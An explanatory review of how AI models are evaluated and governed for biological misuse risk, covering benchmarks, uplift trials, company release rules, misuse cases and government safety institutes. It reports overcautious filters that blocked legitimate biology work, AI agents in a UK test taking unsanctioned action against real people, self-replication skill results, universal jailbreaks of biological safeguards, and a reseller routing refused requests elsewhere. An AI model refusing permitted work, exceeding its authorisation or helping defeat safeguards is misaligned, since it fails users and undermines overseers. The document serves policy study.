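SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is probably the best-known biology benchmark. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question on tests of this type has four to ten statements, and the model must pick out every true one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or AI.

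Even experts score low under these rules. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, and the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that SecureBio had also tested before release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain its result.

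On SecureBio's other exams, the new model scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous human pathogens but lower on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

These scores describe what a model can do, which is more than an ordinary user can get from it. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation and tests versions with some or all of the safeguards switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* treats "railfree" and "helpful-only" as equivalent terms for a version with no safeguards. Testing versions with fewer or no safeguards makes sense because some attackers will get past them.

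Evaluators have to test the safeguards separately, which can reveal faults that exam scores miss. SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can get past the screening of DNA orders. Railfree versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.8% and 69.8% on this test, so the ability had hardly changed. But with only its outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

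Benchmark designers are also trying to make their tests more like real work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a shift at SecureBio from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands harmful capabilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, on the grounds that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights a test in which the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public. The model can't have read the answers, but 21 experiments is a small sample. The same document includes a test by Sequitur Research in which the model carries out laboratory work in simulation, which can show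 whether the model plans the work sensibly but not whether a beginner following the plan would spoil the samples.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming shows how a model behaves in a long conversation. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, three scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They found that it usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail. They thought this would probably limit its value to novices, but it might still help experienced attackers see where a project would get stuck and which direction to take. SecureBio also found that some refusals contained part of the answer, which anyone who only counted refusals would miss.

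However, nobody did the same work without the model for comparison, so this kind of red-teaming yields only expert opinion about how much the model helps. That opinion also depends on who gives it, since experts may find it hard to judge what would help a novice.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues compared novices working with and without AI, a comparison that red-teaming lacks. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one randomly assigned condition. Participants working with AI could use several leading models of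 mid-2025 side by side. Those working without AI had the internet with AI features turned off. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an increase of 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times the rate without AI. Zhang and colleagues say novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is large on either measure and would still be substantial at the bottom of the interval.

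On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. The AI users also outscored the experts, who got 22.2%. AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The AI users scored 53.4% on it and those without AI scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of AI's advantage. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right source. But this explanation is only a guess, because they also accidentally omitted part of the problem's instructions.

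Their claim about safeguards is weaker. They report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But the participants were answering exam questions, and the Virology Capabilities Test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a good safeguard should let many of its questions through. Other users have found the safeguards far more obstructive. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes asking AI agents to fact-check his own review of biosecurity testing. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he eventually checked it by hand.

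### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies were rare and tended to be short or have ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a much bigger one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

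The participants received only safety training and a short course in using AI. They were given objectives for five tasks that used harmless stand-ins and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial is a product of the merger between the two fields. Its funders included the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it. One of the two senior authors works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

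Active Site decided in advance that its main measure would be whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

### What the null result can and can't rule out

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%), so the AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse. The difference is fragile, because one more success would have brought the AI group almost level and two more would have put it ahead.

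A confidence interval gives a range of effects compatible with the data. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two percentages, gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rates that runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Hong and colleagues instead report the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, which is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

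The trial can't tell them apart because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

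The result rules out an effect as large as the one Active Site had planned for. If AI had raised the success rate to 40%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished the three tasks.

The trial's other outcomes mostly favour AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons, and people who stay in a trial can differ from those who drop out. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

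They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which put success on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis afterwards because completion rates were so low, and it uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. If AI helps with cell culture but not with molecular cloning, the average hides that difference, which matters because an attacker has to complete every stage. The most reasonable reading seems to be that AI helps modestly, though how much is uncertain.

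### Why benchmarks and laboratory results diverge

With models of about the same age, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer but made no clear difference to how many completed the central laboratory tasks. The laboratory trial's interval is wide, so chance may explain part of this gap, but there are also good reasons to expect a real difference.

Experts write benchmark questions, and they include the relevant facts in the correct technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant, and beginners can't easily spot a bad answer. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong information, and Hong and colleagues found that people with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones.

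Many users also fail to get the best out of a model. On one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI help scored 42.2%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. In cell culture, participants who used AI more were no more successful than those who used it less. If the obstacle is skill in using AI, uplift could grow as people gain practice and the products become easier to use, even if the models do not improve.

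People often learn manual skills by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But tacit knowledge was a bigger barrier for some tasks than for others. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Automation might also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues cite three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions written by an OpenAI model. An attacker would still need access to such a robot and enough understanding to notice when it went wrong.

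The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything in secret and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, ask another person for advice or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined group might do. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

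### Evidence on biological AI tools

The trials above studied chatbots. The most prominent assessment of biological AI tools is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 National Academies report that the US government commissioned under Executive Order 14110. Its expert committee reviewed existing research and ran no trial, so it could not produce an uplift figure. The committee concluded that the tools of the time could help design simple things such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. It advised agencies to watch for new datasets that might change this conclusion.

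Researchers have since made progress with simpler viruses. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used the Evo family of DNA models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. The researchers started from a known virus rather than designing one from scratch. Chan and colleagues also found no published study that had taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation. The committee's conclusion about human viruses therefore still stands, but anyone citing it should also mention the progress with simpler ones.

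### How quickly results date

Chatbot studies go out of date even sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during Active Site's trial, and participants got access to both in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By the end of that year, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test had risen from 43.8% to about 61%.

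The help a model gives in the laboratory may not rise in proportion to its exam scores. Models that could already outscore virologists in 2025 made little visible difference to completion rates, so another 17 points might have a large effect in the laboratory or almost none. The 2025 result is also no reassurance about current models, which can do much longer pieces of work on their own. Governments would learn more from a larger trial with current models than from a further rise in benchmark scores.

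Results about safeguards can become outdated even without a new model, because refusal behaviour can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models held steady between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts in October to 57% in early November.

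## How AI companies built biological risk into their release rules

Companies have to decide whether to release a finished model even when the evidence on uplift is uncertain, and the largest developers now have written rules for that decision. A company defines a biological capability threshold in advance, tests each new model against it, and judges whether the model has reached it or might have. If so, the company adds safeguards before release, and it publishes at least part of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit evaluator, with first proposing rules of this type. Anthropic adopted its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

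### Claude Opus 4, from threshold to release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had never applied before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out each step. A model would cross the threshold for these safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

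Anthropic consulted experts from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and elsewhere to work out what such help might look like. These consultations suggested that most of the risk lay in long projects, where a user returns to the model repeatedly. Anthropic therefore designed its safeguards to prevent sustained assistance rather than to block every isolated textbook fact.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had tested well below the threshold but had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic then decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model, whether or not they proved necessary. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better on tests about acquiring viruses and gave more worrying responses when experts questioned it. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic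 released it at the same time under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though the evidence did not prove that it had. The company reserved the right to remove the new safeguards if further testing showed that the model had not crossed it.

The burden of proof probably matters more than the wording of the threshold. Developers can use low scores on biology tests to rule out the danger. Once scores are too high for that, they apply stronger safeguards by default, even though high scores don't confirm the danger. This policy is reasonable while laboratory trials are so rare, but it means that the activation of ASL-3 is weak evidence that the danger has arrived.

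The main new safeguard was a set of filters. Anthropic defined prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate language models on them. These models check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, which at first concerned only biological weapons. Slower monitoring software looks for harmful conversations that the filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards. It expected to fix such weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some filters, but Anthropic still monitors their use.

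Filters are useless if a thief copies the model's weights and runs the model elsewhere, so Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a slow transfer would give staff time to notice the theft. The controls mainly target criminals and other non-state groups. In the month it first used the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic (2026)). The company disclosed the change, but the timing is a reason to be less confident in the standard.

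Anthropic published its reasoning but withheld the attack scenarios it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Outsiders could criticise the argument but not check the evidence behind it, and Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

### OpenAI's first "High" classification

OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code for users. It was the first product that OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defined a "High" model as one that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but chose the classification as a precaution.

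The definition came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was unclear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the definition. This is a good objection, because one novice in 10,000 could be a serious problem for a product with very many users, and a company that chooses the percentage after testing can conclude either that its model meets the definition or that it doesn't.

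The High classification soon became routine. In August 2026 OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which it was adding to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore now justifies releasing its main products by pointing to its safeguards, and no longer to the models' limited ability in biology. It invites outsiders to attack those safeguards and, according to the Congressional Research Service, offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

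### The rules in 2026

By May 2026 Anthropic had published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The February 2026 rewrite added public goals for safety and reports that estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has released. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Later versions revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review of the risk reports.

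OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

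Tier 2 measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, which is stricter than measuring it against whatever else is available today. If a company compared each model only with its recent predecessors, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to cross the threshold.

The same document has tiers for cyberattacks and for loss of control, the characteristic fear of AI safety. OpenAI first used this tiered method seriously for biology, and its extension to loss of control is mostly exploratory. OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so it is not purely voluntary.

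OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework beside it, but announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The immediate pressure came from hacking rather than biology. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

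Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its thresholds. In July 2026 Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that its models had not reached the critical level for biology, and that the company would put appropriate safeguards in place before launching any model that did. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It gives trusted researchers and governments wider access, which it counts as a low-risk restricted release.

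Google's verdict looks more reassuring than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the difference may reflect the companies' rules more than their models, because the three word their thresholds differently and may demand different amounts of proof. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind conceded that its estimates of harm from such weapons were highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April 2026 update but found its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

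### What refusals cost biologists

The burden on legitimate researchers became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (HLTH, 2026). AI researchers protested at once, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The protests were awkward for Anthropic because it was promoting the product for drug discovery.

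Anthropic had expected the frustration. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else, and more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, to show why precision is difficult. A filter that blocks questions about isolating toxins would also block that research.

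In August Anthropic retrained the filters, which cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining diversions affected harmless requests. In early November SecureBio found that one Anthropic model still left many harmless prompts unanswered, which suggests that some excessive caution remained.

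Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic offers approved organisations *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but different safeguards. Life scientists apply through a verification programme. By default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter companies with unpublished drug research. In August 2026 Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was building with the US government, and other biologists had to use its Opus models.

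A biologist may lose little on one task and a great deal on another. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. On a broader test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Opus with safeguards scored 58.7%. The scores don't include the time spent rewording blocked questions or waiting for approval.

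### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It knew of no other company that had published such evidence. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does not assert that they intended harm. They had disguised their locations to get access from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the people, institutions or countries.

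The filters restricted the work in two cases. In the first, they blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists, and its operator had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic's ban kept the operator out for only a few days. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the filters on stronger models confined this work to old, weak ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited.

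The filters did not stop the other three researchers. For one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's defences against the immune system. The other two worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and one of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which agents were involved.

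Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to stop novices from reproducing known weapons, but all five users already had scientific training. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably infer a scientist's intentions, and that vetted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the cases do support it. Vetting could still miss a dangerous researcher at a respected institution in an approved country. At least one of these users worked in a credible institutional setting, and Anthropic's suspicions rested partly on links to states and on concealment, neither of which such a researcher might show.

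Anthropic's disclosure does not prove that weapons programmes depend on Claude, and the company does not present the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Panjabi writes of the bird flu case that someone was asking an AI model how the virus becomes able to spread between people, but scientists also study that question to recognise a natural pandemic strain early. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

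### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers biosecurity among other risks. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although it refers vaguely to possible future laws.

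The accord sets no common biological threshold, and Panjabi objects that each company still largely chooses its own safeguards and decides when a risk is serious enough to act on. Two signatories could test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have complied. Amodei signed the accord but, according to Basu, told reporters it was only "a start". Around the same time, he urged the United Nations Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

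### What company rules do not reach

Company rules lose most of their effect once a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer cannot monitor users or repair a faulty filter in copies that people already have. It can still test the model beforehand and decide not to release the weights, but it cannot recall them if releasing them proves to be a mistake. The chikungunya case shows that one company's refusal also achieves little if a comparable model elsewhere will answer.

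Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, weakens the rules further. Anthropic has accused seven laboratories in China of covertly distilling Claude, and none of the accord's signatories is Chinese. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over.

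Biological AI tools mostly fall outside these rules too. The three companies wrote their frameworks for their own frontier models, but many biological tools come from university laboratories that have signed no commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the July 2026 US policy against high-risk life sciences research also does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

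Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, addresses some of these limits. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish the findings and answer to a public agency. A separate part on societal resilience proposes ways to prepare for threats that AI may accelerate, particularly biological and cyber ones. This preparation would help even against an attacker whose model came from a developer with no safeguards.

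## Biological misuse in the work of government AI safety institutes

When a company tests its own model for biological risk, it also decides whether the results justify a release. Government testers have no product to sell, and some can see intelligence about weapons programmes that is unavailable to companies. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each given an AI body some responsibility for dealing with biological misuse. The British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation, whereas EU law requires developers to assess the risk.

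### How an institute tests a private model

The first step is an agreement, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a company to hand over an unreleased model. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the US institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Early access lets a company fix a problem before the public can exploit it, and continued access after release lets the institute check the product people actually use.

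Like SecureBio, government testers want to see what a model can do without its filters. CAISI's May 2026 agreements therefore allow developers to supply models with reduced or no safeguards for national security testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

Staff are hard to find. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning engineers, behavioural scientists and specialists in biological weapons policy. Recruits must pass two levels of security vetting, and the higher level typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Vetting allows the team to work closely with the security services, but it excludes many foreign scientists from a field already short of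 people. Most salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, well below what Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for senior biology posts.

UK AISI runs much the same kinds of tests as private evaluators, plus long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol. It also attacks companies' safeguards and tells the companies what weaknesses it finds so they can fix them.

The public learns much less. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies. It still withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which is sensible because a good test of dangerous knowledge could also serve as a guide to it. The case for withholding a model's overall score is weaker. In 2026 the institute published hacking results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and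 Claude Mythos Preview, but its *Updates on AISI's work* lists no equivalent results for biology that year.

### UK AISI

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) began testing models in November 2023 and published its first chemical and biological results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Chemical and biological misuse remained a priority. By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

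The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the fullest public account of its biology work and draws on two years of testing and more than 30 models. On a private set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, human experts scored 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the experts. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models beat the experts by almost 90%.

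UK AISI describes these results as surpassing "PhD-level" expertise, which slightly overstates them. Its expert group also included people it considered equivalent to doctorate holders, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have little laboratory experience. AI models also graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still working on how to validate such graders.

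The uplift studies are more informative because they involve people. UK AISI reported that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure as non-experts using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds makes an effect sound larger than a ratio of success rates would. UK AISI did not report the success rates alongside the ratio, but if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. UK AISI also checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, a step missing from the 2024 planning exercises.

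The institute also found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site's trial found no such relationship in cell culture. People who ask a chatbot more questions may be more persistent, so the institute's finding does not establish that the chatbot caused their success. The institute had also published too little about its study for outsiders to reconcile the finding with Active Site's result.

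UK AISI's work on safeguards shows that years of attention to biology have made biological safeguards harder to defeat. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the time required increased. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading system, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. The institute usually found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to defeat. It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model is.

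UK AISI has since paid more attention to biological AI tools. In October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and alter. Leaving hazardous data out of their training removed dangerous abilities and did little damage to useful ones, but further training might restore the dangerous abilities, as it did with Evo 2. A second study tested whether coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection.

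UK AISI also studies loss of control. In its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute saw no model attempt to copy itself spontaneously. Its biologists and AI control specialists work under one mandate, which makes it a clear example of a shared institution.

UK AISI's access to models has become less certain. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would refuse to let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Also in 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute later tightened its testing environment. Nothing public shows that the incident caused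 the refusals, but companies have good reason to ask how securely a government will hold a model with its safeguards removed.

A month later, both companies committed resources to a different British body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. This independent non-profit will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Their share is computing power, credits for using their models, privileged access and technical support, so it probably costs them less than its stated value. The lab could do a great deal for biological defence, but the British government will rely on two companies for a flagship biosecurity project while one of its own institutes tries to persuade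 them to submit their models for inspection.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute took up biology early. In 2024 it asked for public comment on the risks of chemical and biological AI models, and in April of that year it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart. That November it set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in experts from other parts of government, including the defence and energy departments and the National Institutes of Health. The institute needs these outside experts because, as part of a standards agency, it has little reason to employ many weapons scientists itself.

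In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This replaced a broad AI safety mandate with one that emphasises national security and American competitiveness. CAISI remained part of NIST, which separately works on standards for DNA screening.

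On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new mandate, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Five major American developers had now agreed to let the government test their models before release. Experts from other agencies contribute through TRAINS, which continued after CAISI was renamed.

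The agreements show that CAISI can get access, but they reveal little about how it uses that access in biology. CAISI has its own head of chemical and biological work, yet the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it published with UK AISI in July 2026 dealt with hacking. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what companies were being asked to do, in biology or any other area.

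*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a legal requirement to test advanced models for biosecurity risks before release and to report incidents afterwards, with a federal body such as CAISI setting the standards. Such a law would end CAISI's dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies now treat CAISI as a partner, but the law would make it more like a regulator, and they might become less willing to volunteer information.

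### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which treats chemical and biological risk as a systemic risk, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission uses the Code as a reference when it judges their alternative methods. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

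The requirement leaves companies a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) identifies gaps in what companies test, how they test it and what happens afterwards.

Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their results. For example, OpenAI's 2021 baseline would produce a higher uplift figure for the same model than a baseline of today's internet would.

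Most assessments also focus on the public version of a model. They cover trusted access programmes, such as Anthropic's for life scientists, less consistently, although these programmes can change the risk considerably.

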